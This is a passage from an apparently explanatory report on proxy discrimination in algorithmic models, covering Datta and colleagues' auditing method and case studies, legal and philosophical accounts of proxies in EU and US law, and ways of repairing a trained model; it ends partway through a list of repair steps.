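
Datta and colleagues tried out such judgements on five cases, three about privacy and two about discrimination.

| Decision | Protected information | Witness | The researchers' view |
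|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive advertising | Religion | Low education | Potentially concerning |
| Student support | Alcohol use | Little study time | Appropriate |
| Credit card advertising | Health | Number of children | Possibly inappropriate |
| Credit card advertising | Health | Income of $33,315 or less | Justifiable |
| Consumer credit in Japan | Gender | Joblessness | Excusable |
| Firefighter promotions | Race | Exam rule for each rank | Reveals the source of the dispute |

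The contraceptive case used a 1987 survey of Indonesian women. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict whether a woman used no contraception, a short-term method or a long-term method, and assumed that users of short-term methods would be more receptive to advertisements. They withheld a column recording whether each woman was Muslim. The part of the tree most closely associated with religion predicted no contraception for women under 31 with below-average education and fewer than four children. On its own, the test for education was even more closely associated with religion and nearly as influential.

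The researchers found this potentially concerning because the purpose was only advertising. One could reply that schooling affects contraceptive use independently of religion. An auditor could test this by comparing women of the same religion. If education still predicts their contraceptive use, it is more than a proxy for religion. Even then, better-targeted advertising may seem too weak a reason to sort women by something so closely correlated with their religion.

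In the student case, the researchers used a model and about 700 records from Portuguese public schools to predict whose grades would suffer, so that an adviser could step in. The model predicted failure for students who studied at most five hours a week and whose fathers had below-average education, and this combination was a proxy for alcohol use. Study time alone had more influence on the predictions and was nearly as closely associated with drinking. The researchers accepted its use because it was clearly relevant to grades. Father's education alone would have worried them, because the model would have been inferring a student's behaviour from family history. The combination still includes father's education, and accepting study time doesn't settle whether that part is acceptable.

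The credit card case used data on roughly 10,000 families. One model, used to identify people with student loans, contained a branch on the number of children that gave worse outcomes to people with more children. Another, used to identify people who already had credit cards, tested for low income. The researchers thought the use of children might be inappropriate and the use of income justifiable. They objected to the first model because it disadvantaged larger families, though the rule they were testing protected health information. A card company could also argue that the number of children is relevant because it affects household spending. Both judgments may be right, but the stated reasons don't explain why the two uses should be treated differently.

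The Japanese data, collected in 1992, covered 125 credit applicants and included an expert's lending rules. One rule rejected jobless, unmarried women, and a comment in the file called it "quite discriminatory" but true to Japanese reality. Datta and colleagues removed gender and trained a decision tree on the remaining data. The whole model had an association of only 0.005 with gender, while the test for joblessness at its root had an association of 0.020. If two variables are evenly split, an association of 0.020 means they agree about 62% of the time. The researchers suggested that business necessity could excuse the test. A lender can reasonably ask whether applicants have work, but if women lack work because employers won't hire them, the test would carry that discrimination into lending.

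### The firefighter exams

In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven's rule made firefighters eligible for promotion if they scored at least 70% and ranked among the top *n* + 2 candidates for *n* vacancies. No minority candidate qualified for lieutenant, and only three qualified for captain. The department then promoted nobody. Some test-takers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in 2009.

Datta and colleagues rely on the whole rule having a weaker association with race (0.044) than either of its two branches (0.051 and 0.060). These differences are too small to be strong evidence. If 50 of the 118 candidates were from minorities and 23 candidates qualified, 3 of them from minorities, the association between qualifying and race would be 0.043. It would be 0.059 if 2 of the 23 were from minorities, and 0.030 if 4 were. One person's result can therefore change the association about as much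 as the largest difference in the real figures.

The association is unlikely to be due to chance, because a random draw of 23 people from this invented group would include three or fewer minority candidates well under 1% of the time. Qualifying for lieutenant showed with certainty that a candidate was white, but the scores are low because the measure averages over all candidates, most of whom didn't qualify. Whether the exam was acceptable depends largely on whether it identified good officers, which no association with race can show.

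### Relevance to the decision

The verdicts on study time, income and joblessness all rest on the argument that a decision-maker may use facts relevant to the decision. By this argument, the school may use study time because it is relevant to grades, even though it also predicts drinking.

A rule that lets decision-makers use any relevant information permits too much. Race and sex often help to predict outcomes that banks and employers care about, and *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) points out that the law restricts their use even when it is rational. Relevance could still be the test for everything except protected attributes, but it would have to mean more than predictive power. Training favours features that predict the outcome, so nearly every learned proxy would pass a test of predictive power alone.

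Tschantz describes a stricter standard proposed by Westreich and Grimmelmann, who want employers to show that a model's scores explain job performance and don't merely correlate with it. Study time would probably meet a similar standard, since extra studying plausibly raises grades. A father's education might meet it too, since an educated parent can help with homework, but that was the feature the researchers found suspect.

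### Usefulness that comes from the protected fact

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) propose a test based on why a feature is useful. Suppose a law bars life insurers from using genetic information, and an insurer uses a model that sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members tend to have the genetic predisposition. If the model had everyone's genetic test results, membership would not improve its predictions. The insurer is therefore using membership to get the information that the law bars it from using, and a law that allowed this would achieve little. Lotion purchases in the earlier example are a proxy for pregnancy for the same reason.

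In *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, Prince (2020) also requires that the feature disproportionately harm a protected group. One of her examples is a car insurer that uses purchases at a men's clothing store, which predict claims because they indicate gender. The requirement suits discrimination better than privacy, because a pregnant customer can object to a shop acting on her pregnancy even if she gets useful coupons.

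Hellman's counterexample is a bank whose model uses zip codes, has no data on race, and disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. Zip codes also reflect wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment after the bank controlled for race. If a proxy must be useful *only* because of the protected fact, the bank isn't using a proxy, although many people would consider this a standard case of proxy use.

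A looser test can count too many features as proxies. Tschantz quotes a passage in which Prince and Schwarcz require only that a practice's usefulness derive "at least in part" from its disparate impact. Zip codes could then count, but so could income wherever it differs between racial groups. Insurance researchers have methods that estimate how much of a feature's effect comes from the protected attribute. These methods offer a middle course, but somebody would still have to decide how much to allow.

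### Replacing a withheld attribute

Another complaint is that a model uses a proxy in place of an attribute that was withheld from it. If a rule withholds religion so that religion won't affect decisions, a model that uses a substitute for it seems to defeat the rule's purpose.

Tschantz shows that replacing an attribute is different from using information about it, and that either can happen without the other. Suppose religion predicts repayment, and a lender barred from using it buys credit reports instead. The reports predict repayment equally well and are unrelated to religion. They replace religion in the model, but the rule has worked as intended. Some training methods, such as ridge regression, give weight to nearly every feature that predicts the outcome. A model trained this way might use a feature for its association with religion even when religion is also an input. The feature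 then acts as a proxy without replacing anything. Replacement therefore seems objectionable only when the substitute carries the protected information, and the objection is then to using that information.

### Unequal outcomes

One could instead judge proxies by their results. On this view, restrictions on using race exist to prevent unequal results between racial groups, so a proxy that produces such results is objectionable however it got into the model.

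Finding a proxy and a gap in the same system doesn't show that the proxy causes the gap, which could come from another part of the model. Tschantz outlines an experiment to test whether it does. An auditor takes many data sets, removes the proxy from a random half of them, and checks whether the model's decisions are then less often associated with the protected attribute. The result can depend on how the auditor removes the proxy. For example, replacing everyone's value with the average may have a different effect from marking the value as missing. Retraining the model without the proxy would test the training method, not the model in use.

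The premise about the restriction's purpose is the weak one. It fits lending cases better than pregnancy cases, as the example of the masked retailer showed. And if only results matter, auditors could compare results without ever looking for proxies.

### Intent

Tschantz finds general agreement that it is wrong to use a proxy to harm a protected group out of hostility. Some go further and say nothing counts as a proxy without intent. Hellman attributes this view to American constitutional law, citing a 1979 case about a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs. At the time, 97.7% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it.

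Most proxies that training produces are unintended, so this view would excuse nearly all of them. It also gives operators a reason not to look for them. Tschantz describes how the legal scholars Alexander and Cole hesitate to condemn an institution that doesn't know its criterion works through race. They admit that rewarding ignorance is uncomfortable, and that keeping a proxy after discovering it is hard to distinguish from choosing it knowingly, though they leave open whether even that might sometimes be acceptable. A company that keeps a proxy after an audit has shown it the witness can no longer claim ignorance.

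### Hellman's two questions

Hellman also discusses accounts based on history. In the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's version, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. The feature need not correlate at all with the protected group today. This account fits zip codes well but not the Facebook group, which people might join even in a society that had never mistreated anyone because of their genes.

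Hellman thinks each of these accounts describes a way people use the word "proxy", but none gives its one true meaning. She argues that the more important question is whether to treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected attribute. Using a proxy in this normative sense isn't always wrong, but it requires the same strong justification as using the attribute itself.

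Which uses are acceptable depends on the setting, as her comparison with voting shows. If a club member appoints a friend to vote for them, the friend is the member's proxy even if their opinions rarely correlate. If the club's president appoints the substitute, the substitute may be the member's proxy under the rules, but not in the sense that matters, because a vote should be an exercise of the voter's own autonomy.

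Hellman argues that, for discrimination, the answer depends on what it means to treat people worse "because of" a trait and why society protects that trait. If "because of" refers to the decision-maker's own reasons, only deliberately chosen proxies count, and trained models contain almost none. If it refers to causes, all the accounts above remain possible.

She takes the causal view herself, and holds that traits such as race and sex are protected because treating people differently by them is especially likely to demean them. A feature therefore counts as a proxy only if using it sends a similar message. A hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, is using a proxy for sex, because excluding those graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Zip codes in lending are a less clear case, since their well-known history gives them some racial meaning.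 She argues that a college's preference for applicants who would be the first in their families to graduate is not a proxy for race, even if the college adopts it to admit more Black and Latino students.

This answer works less well for the proxies that audits find. A test deep inside a decision tree conveys little to people who never learn of it, and a weighted mixture of 58 census variables has no obvious social meaning. Alexander and Cole similarly argue that covert proxies don't reinforce negative attitudes the way open use of race does.

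But Hellman's general argument doesn't depend on her own answers, and it seems to extend to privacy. If pregnancy deserves protection because a woman should control who acts on it, then a shop needs the same justification to use a score built from her lotion and zinc purchases as it would to use her medical record, whatever message that sends. On this reading, the scores for association and influence describe a relationship, and reviewers still need an argument for treating the proxy like the protected information.

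### Deciding what race is

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* (Gamal, 2026) raises a problem that comes before any of these judgements, which is that separating race from its proxies requires a view of what race is without them. To test whether a feature is a proxy for race, an auditor needs a record of people's race, which usually comes from self-description or an institution's classification. Institutions have historically classified people by ancestry, birthplace, religion and similar features, which auditors now treat as possible proxies.

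Judges have not settled what counts as a proxy for race. The Supreme Court held that Hawaii had used ancestry as a proxy for race when it limited certain elections to descendants of people living on the islands in 1778. It did so even though the rule admitted some white voters and excluded people of purely Polynesian descent whose ancestors had lived elsewhere. Justice Clarence Thomas, by contrast, treated laws for "freedmen" after the Civil War as race-neutral because not all Black Americans had been slaves, though being a freedman must have been very strongly associated with being Black. Courts have also declined to recognise some hairstyles closely associated with race as proxies for it.

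Gamal objects that judges present such conclusions as self-evident when they are political. Developers now make similar choices with less scrutiny, for example when they delete zip codes but keep other features that correlate with race about as closely. Gamal argues that no purely technical method can determine which features to exclude, and that whoever decides should defend the choice using principles of equality.

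The philosopher Lily Hu argues that some social facts correlated with being Black are part of what it is to be Black. If Hu is right, a model that uses those facts is using race itself. Hellman partly answers this by arguing that the distinction between a proxy for a trait and a part of it often makes no practical difference. An employer that refuses to hire wheelchair users should face the same scrutiny whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or part of it. She concedes that some features could be part of a protected category without meeting a given test for proxies. Her reply also does not solve the measurement problem, because an association score depends on how the records classify people. That problem is much smaller for pregnancy, which a medical test can establish.

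### Who sets the thresholds

People also have to choose ε and δ. Datta and colleagues compare this to choosing the parameters of differential privacy, and suggest that reviewers could start with the witnesses that score highest on both measures. That makes sense for a team with limited time, but setting a high threshold means accepting everything below it without review. With both thresholds at 0.1, as in the study of marital status, reviewers would have seen neither the firefighter exams nor the test for joblessness.

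Datta and colleagues observe that reviewers can dismiss a false alarm caused by unrepresentative data. But if such data cause the search to miss a real proxy, reviewers have no witness to examine. This is a reason to search with low thresholds and let reviewers decide which uses to excuse, though they will have more witnesses to read.

A company that sets its own thresholds has an interest in setting them high. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on permissible "proxy power" over time, as courts and developers learn more about what variables can do. *The Proxy Problem* (Sloan and Warner, 2019) proposes that a federal agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, help regulate proxies. Tschantz is more doubtful about drawing lines. He finds no firm cut-offs and warns that research aiming to define and eliminate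 proxy discrimination must either adopt an artificially narrow definition or disallow almost all classification.

### How much the judgement has to do

An obvious objection to the 2017 theory is that it depends mostly on human judgement. If a compliance team approved every witness, any system would satisfy the definition, and two conscientious teams could disagree about whether using the number of children is acceptable. Datta and colleagues appealed to relevance, the effect on larger families, business necessity and the purpose of advertising, but did not say which should prevail when they conflict.

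The objection is correct, but it also applies to the alternatives. Kilbertus and colleagues have to choose which variables to label as proxies, an auditor who exempts an input has to justify the exemption, and anyone who compares outcomes has to decide how large a gap to tolerate. With a witness, people at least have a specific question to argue about, such as whether a school may use study time. A regulator could also require teams to record a reason for each verdict and apply it to later witnesses. A team that had decided income was relevant would then have to explain why the number of children was not relevant.

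## What laws say about proxies

Lawmakers and courts rarely measure association or influence, but many legal rules contain a version of one of these conditions. Privacy laws mostly depend on whether data reveal a protected fact, which is a question of association. Discrimination laws depend on how a decision-maker used a criterion, why, and with what result.

| Rule | Link with the protected fact | Role in the decision | Possible excuse |
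|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Data reveal the fact, even indirectly | None needed | Listed exceptions, such as explicit consent |
| Washington's health-data act | Company derives health information from other data | None needed | Consent, or need for a requested service |
| EU direct discrimination | Criterion "inextricably linked" to the trait | Significant influence | Almost none |
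| Indirect discrimination, disparate impact | Results fall harder on one group | A rule or practice produces the gap | A good enough justification |
| US credit rule since July 2026 | Criterion functions as a proxy | Lender meant to favour or disfavour a group | Lack of intent |

### Data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation.

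In August 2022, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the prohibition also covers indirect evidence (case C-184/20). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and it published the declarations online with the name of each person's spouse or partner. Readers can usually deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, so the Court held that publishing the names counted as processing special-category data.

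The second ruling, in October 2024, concerned a German pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon (case C-21/23). Some customers were presumably buying for someone else, but the Court held that the order details were health data even if it was only probable that the customer would take the medicine.

EU law therefore accepts an imperfect association, but the Court set no threshold. It also considered what someone could deduce from a single order, not how well orders predict health across a population. A shop's record of who bought a pregnancy test seems close to the pharmacy's orders. A record of who bought unscented lotion is much harder to classify. If it counts because the purchase makes it more likely that the buyer is pregnant, then records of many other purchases count too, and the law would protect nearly everything, as Solove warned.

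In a 2023 ruling on Meta (case C-252/21), the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company is trying to obtain it. The prohibition also covers data that doesn't affect any decision, because storing data counts as processing. A shop that kept sensitive orders on file and never acted on them would still need an exception.

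Two other EU provisions do restrict use. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits basing a fully automated decision with serious consequences for a person on special-category data, unless safeguards are in place and either the person has explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses such data. Combined with the Court's rulings, these provisions come close to use privacy, because data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact get the same treatment as the fact itself. Neither provision specifies how much influence the data must have for the restriction to apply.

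In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU data law called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited the special categories to data that *directly* reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. The Commission dropped that change from the published proposal and instead added an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system or its training data despite efforts to keep them out. The two rulings would survive if the EU adopted the package as proposed.

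### Health inferences in North America

In January 2014, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that Google had used indirect but sensitive information about a man's health without the express consent that Canadian law required. The man had searched online for devices that treat sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, and then saw advertisements for them on unrelated websites. Google's policy already prohibited this kind of targeting, but some advertisers had ignored it and Google's monitoring had not stopped them. Google agreed to improve its checks.

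The finding resembles a judgement about proxy use. The searches indicated a health condition and determined which advertisements the man saw. Nobody had to show that he had sleep apnoea or that Google had recorded him as having it.

Washington's My Health My Data Act is unusual in using the word "proxy" in its definition of protected data. The definition covers information that a company derives from nonhealth information, "such as proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data", and processes to associate a consumer with health data. It expressly includes data produced by algorithms or machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data are necessary to provide something the consumer has requested.

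For the Act to apply, the company must process the information in order to identify someone's health, as Target did with its pregnancy score. A model that never computes such a score may fall outside the Act, even if it picks out the same women. The 2017 definition would treat that model the same as Target's if it contained a strong enough proxy. The Act would also cover a pregnancy score that the company stored and never used, although the 2017 definition would not count it as proxy use.

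Nevada passed a similar law in 2023 that also names proxy data. It covers information that a company uses to identify a consumer's health status and excludes information about shopping habits that the company does not use for that purpose. This resolves the problem of the lotion receipt more clearly than the European rulings do, but leaves the same gap for models that never explicitly infer anything.

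### Treatment and impact

Discrimination law in the United States and the EU distinguishes between treating people worse because of a protected trait and applying a neutral rule that puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage. These are called *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact* in the United States, and *direct* and *indirect discrimination* in the EU.

The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma or passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. The Court held that the employment statute prohibited them even without intent to discriminate.

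In a typical disparate-impact case against an employer, the plaintiff first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a group. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would have served the employer's needs. EU law treats indirect discrimination in a broadly similar way, and a practice is lawful if it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

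None of this requires finding a proxy inside a model, because the legal test is whether the practice behind a gap between groups is justified. Without such a gap, the masked retailer would be hard to challenge. Where there is a gap, a witness could help identify the practice responsible, or a narrower model that avoids that practice.

Disparate treatment also fits learned proxies poorly, because American law generally requires either an explicit classification or a discriminatory purpose. As Weerts and colleagues explain, most scholars have therefore assumed that a developer can avoid disparate treatment by leaving protected traits out of a model, unless someone chooses the remaining variables in order to harm a group. Direct discrimination in the EU requires no intent, so European law can more easily treat a learned proxy like the trait itself.

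### The test of an inextricable link

The EU's Court of Justice established in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. A Dutch training centre had considered Elisabeth Dekker the best candidate for a job but turned her down because its insurer would not cover the cost of her maternity leave. The Court held that this cost was no defence and that it made no difference that all the candidates were women.

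That last point shows how the legal idea differs from a statistical one. Because all the applicants were women, an auditor would have found no association between pregnancy and sex among them. The Court reasoned instead that only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy.

Courts have since described such a criterion as "inextricably linked" to a protected trait. Weerts and colleagues divide the test into proxy capacity (the criterion has such a link) and proxy use (applying it led to someone being treated less favourably). These two parts correspond to association and influence in Datta and colleagues' definition, and no other legal rule on proxies resembles that definition as closely.

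For a proxy to count as direct discrimination, British courts require an "exact correspondence" with the protected trait, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the trait, but not everyone with the trait has to be disadvantaged. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man aged 60 to 64 had to pay while a woman of the same age did not. This was direct sex discrimination, even though the policy treated men and women of other ages alike.

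The two-way measure of association, *d*, would vary greatly here depending on the population. Among swimmers aged 60 to 64, pension status and sex determine each other, so *d* is 1. If half of all swimmers are women, and 10% of each sex are aged 60 to 64 and 20% are older, *d* across all swimmers is only about 0.005. An auditor looking for this kind of discrimination would have to search subgroups, which risks false alarms.

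The Court of Justice is less strict than the British courts about how exactly a proxy must match a protected characteristic. *WABE* (2021) concerned employers that banned visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief. The court held that a ban on all such signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. It held that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering or similar item. Such a ban does not match religion exactly, since it would also catch someone who wore a large political badge.

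A strong correlation between a proxy and a protected characteristic may not be enough for a court to find an inextricable link between them. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a customer born in Bosnia for additional proof of identity. The Court held that country of birth alone does not establish membership of an ethnic group. Partly for this reason, Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would find an inextricable link between birth in Laos and race in the Adult data. They are more confident about "husband" and "wife", since a person's sex determines which applies.

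Courts appear to require a deterministic relationship between a proxy and the protected trait, not just a probable one. Judges often test for this by asking whether the criterion would have applied to the person *but for* the protected trait. A man of 62 would have received his pension but for his sex. In a country without same-sex marriage, a gay couple might have married but for their sexual orientation, so a credit model that rewarded marriage would discriminate directly. This is an interpretation, since the courts have never spelled out the requirement, and the case law is intuitive and sometimes inconsistent.

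The influence condition is easier to meet. The criterion need not be the main reason for the decision, but it must have significantly influenced it, not just been a background fact. Weerts and colleagues imagine a women-only gym that dismisses an employee for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She could not have stolen from it if she had been a man, but the gym dismissed her because of the theft. Simulated changes to a model's inputs can show whether a criterion altered a decision, though a court would also want to know whether the effect on the decision left this particular person worse off.

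Direct discrimination generally cannot be justified. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums even though sex helps to predict claims. A criterion's relevance is therefore no defence if the criterion is inextricably linked to a protected trait, but it may be a complete defence if the link is slightly weaker. The normative judgement in the 2017 theory has no such cutoff, because reviewers can excuse a perfect proxy as well as a weak one.

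Most learned proxies probably fall on the weaker side. Lotion purchases that match pregnancy nine times in ten are not a deterministic proxy, and neither is a mixture of 58 census variables. Some combinations of features could have a stronger link. For example, precise location data can show that someone uses a women's toilet or attends a mosque, and a model that targets advertisements by location could learn to respond to either. No court has settled how complicated such a combination can be. Weerts and colleagues offer their test as a way to find warning signs, and caution that a model that passes may still discriminate.

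### Proxies chosen on purpose

American federal policy has moved towards defining proxies by intent. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), a memorandum by the Attorney General, describes "unlawful proxies" as neutral criteria that an organisation intentionally uses as substitutes for race, sex or another protected trait. Under the guidance, a criterion becomes a problem if the organisation selects it because it correlates with the trait, or applies it with intent to advantage or disadvantage people based on the trait.

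The memorandum is mainly about diversity programmes, so its examples are criteria that might favour minorities or women. They include asking job applicants about "lived experience", recruiting in places chosen for their racial composition, and asking for essays about overcoming obstacles. The definition would also cover criteria used against these groups, such as a bank's use of zip codes to avoid Black borrowers.

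Under this definition, two institutions could use the same criterion and only one would break the law. The memorandum objects to a scholarship for first-generation students if the aim is to increase participation by particular racial groups, but not if the aim is unrelated to race. Hellman would not call the criterion a proxy for race in either case.

*DOJ Issued New Guidance on Unlawful Discrimination* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025) describes the US Department of Justice's memorandum as a reinterpretation of the law that prohibits many activities previously understood to be legal. The memorandum's recommended practices are not binding, but organisations that ignore its interpretation could lose federal grants.

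One of those practices is to evaluate neutral criteria for "proxy effects" before using them and to document the result. But the memorandum also warns that an intent to influence demographic representation risks violating the law, and it cites *Ricci*, which the firefighters won after the city discarded exam results because of race. Suppose an employer discovers that its hiring model uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race. Removing the feature because it is irrelevant to the job seems safe, but removing it to hire more Black applicants seems riskier, even though the resulting model would be the same. The employer therefore has good reason to record why it removed the feature.

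### Lending after the 2026 rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits American lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, sex, religion and several other traits. From 1977, its implementing regulation, Regulation B, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", meaning liability for disparate impact. A final rule published in April by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removes that statement and says that the Act provides for no such test. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

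The official commentary still covers proxies, but only neutral criteria that function as proxies and are "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people based on protected traits. The wording closely follows the Justice Department's memorandum. Under this reading, a lending model that learned to use zip codes as a proxy for race, without anyone wanting it to, would apparently not violate the Act. The lender's position is less clear once an audit has revealed the proxy. The lender would then know about it, but under the reasoning in the Massachusetts veterans case, knowing about an effect is different from acting in order to bring it about.

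The Bureau mainly argues that the statute lacks the kind of language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other laws. The 1977 regulation was based on congressional reports instead. Supporters of the change added that fear of liability pushes lenders to consider race when designing their policies, which the Act was meant to prevent.

Opponents replied that the phrase "on the basis of" can cover consequences as well as motives. They also pointed out that the Act makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation were intentional. A 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* and stated that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. Some opponents argued that disparate impact matters particularly for AI-driven credit models, where intent is hard to prove. This last argument is the strongest for learned proxies, which usually involve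 no intent, but it concerns what the law should cover more than what Congress wrote.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. One federal appeals court has held that it does, and others have assumed so without deciding. Since 2024, courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued on October 29 to overturn the rule. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them. Theirs was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

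American lenders can still face disparate-impact claims. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the rule does not affect liability under the Fair Housing Act or state laws. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, so they remain possible for mortgages, but borrowers refused a credit card or a car loan may have to rely on state law. Federal enforcement has also shrunk. A 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Federal Trade Commission, which Sloan and Warner had proposed as a possible regulator of proxies, stopped enforcing it in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

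The rule also limits special purpose credit programmes, which lend to groups that have had difficulty getting credit. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. A bank might switch to a neutral criterion such as neighbourhood, but this could count as an intentional proxy if the bank chose the neighbourhoods for their racial composition. In *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced on November 18 that several states opposed a federal investigation of one such programme, run by Wells Fargo.

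### State rules that name proxies

California and Illinois address proxies in their rules on automated hiring. California's regulations, which took effect on October 1, 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected trait. They prohibit employers from using an automated system that discriminates on a protected basis, subject to the usual defences. They also treat an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, as relevant to a discrimination case, along with the quality of the tests and the employer's response to the results. Employers therefore have a legal reason to look for proxies, although ignoring the results of a test could count against them.

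The California definition requires only that a feature be closely associated with protected information, and it sets no threshold for "closely". The feature's influence on decisions matters because the law is broken only if the employer's system discriminates. A correlated feature that a model ignores would therefore be a proxy under the definition, but its presence would not by itself break the law.

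An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in hiring, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. It also prohibits them from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. Because the statute names the variable, nobody has to decide how strong its association with a protected class must be. But the statute does not define when an employer uses a zip code as a proxy. An employer that uses it to estimate commuting time would presumably deny doing so. A model could also learn much the same information from a school or a telephone number, and then only the broader rule about effects would apply.

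States and industry are now fighting over disparate-impact rules, which judge practices by their effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reported in September that 14 state attorneys general had issued guidance promising to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and other areas. The same month, mortgage lenders asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. They argue that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026). A national lender may therefore have to remove a proxy to satisfy one state while making sure that its reasons for removing it satisfy the federal government.

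### Permission to hold the protected fact

Searching for proxies usually requires data on the protected trait, which privacy law may prevent an auditor from processing. Europe's broad definition of special-category data makes this harder, because an auditor who estimated ethnicity from names and addresses would probably be processing such data too. The 2023 ruling on Meta implies that mistakes in the estimates would not be a defence. Auditors can process data on sex and age under the GDPR's ordinary rules because these are not special categories, but pregnancy is health information, so processing it requires an exception.

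The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created a specific permission. Article 10(5) allows providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, to process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must meet several conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough
- the provider limits reuse of the data, secures them and controls who has access
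- no other party receives or can access the data
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends
- the provider records why it needed the data

This suits an internal audit of the kind Datta and colleagues had in mind. It is less helpful to an outside auditor, since the third condition seems to rule out handing over the data. The permission also covers only high-risk systems, so a shop's system for choosing who gets coupons would probably not qualify. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

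The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 gives a more general permission. It lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, for example by auditing their decisions, but not to make decisions about a particular person. This is a clear example of a law that restricts how data are used.

In American credit law, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions include mortgage monitoring and "self-tests", in which a lender checks its own compliance. The CFPB retained the rule that a lender may not consider information gathered only for a self-test when evaluating an applicant. If the lender corrects any likely violation it finds, the results are privileged, so regulators and applicants cannot obtain them or use them against the lender.

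The privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as a survey of applicants or a trial with people posing as borrowers. It does not cover analysis of existing loan files. A lender that used existing records to search its credit model for proxies would probably not be protected, and could later have to give the list of witnesses to someone suing it.

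## Removing a prohibited proxy

Once people have judged a witness unacceptable, the operator can edit the trained model or train a new one differently. Editing leaves most of the model unchanged but requires access to its program. Retraining works for more kinds of model, but most retraining methods limit something other than proxy use.

| Method | What it limits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the trained model | Association or influence of each part judged unacceptable | The program, and a sample with the protected attribute |
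| Dropping features | Which inputs the model receives | Retraining, and the protected attribute to choose the features |
| Transforming the data | How well the inputs predict the protected attribute | Retraining, and often the protected attribute of new people too |
| Adding a penalty | How well the outputs predict the protected attribute | Control of the training, and the protected attribute in the training data |
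| Averaging out the attribute | The part of an input's effect that comes from predicting the attribute | A model trained with the attribute |
| Adjusting a feature | How revealing one input's most revealing value is | Retraining, and the protected attribute in the training data |

### Repairing the trained model

The repair algorithm that Datta and colleagues published in 2017 replaces parts of a program with constants. A constant is the same for everyone, so it can't carry information about anyone. The algorithm has five steps:

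1. The detection software lists every part of the program that reaches both thresholds, and people strike out the uses they accept.
2. The algorithm takes one of the remaining witnesses and collects the expressions near it. These are the witness itself, its parts and, if the witness is a test in a decision tree, the two branches that follow the test and all their parts.
3. For each expression, the algorithm finds the constant that would cost the least accuracy. For a branch of a tree, this is the most common correct answer among the people who reach it.
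4. It discards any replacement that leaves the witness above both thresholds, and makes the most accurate of the others.
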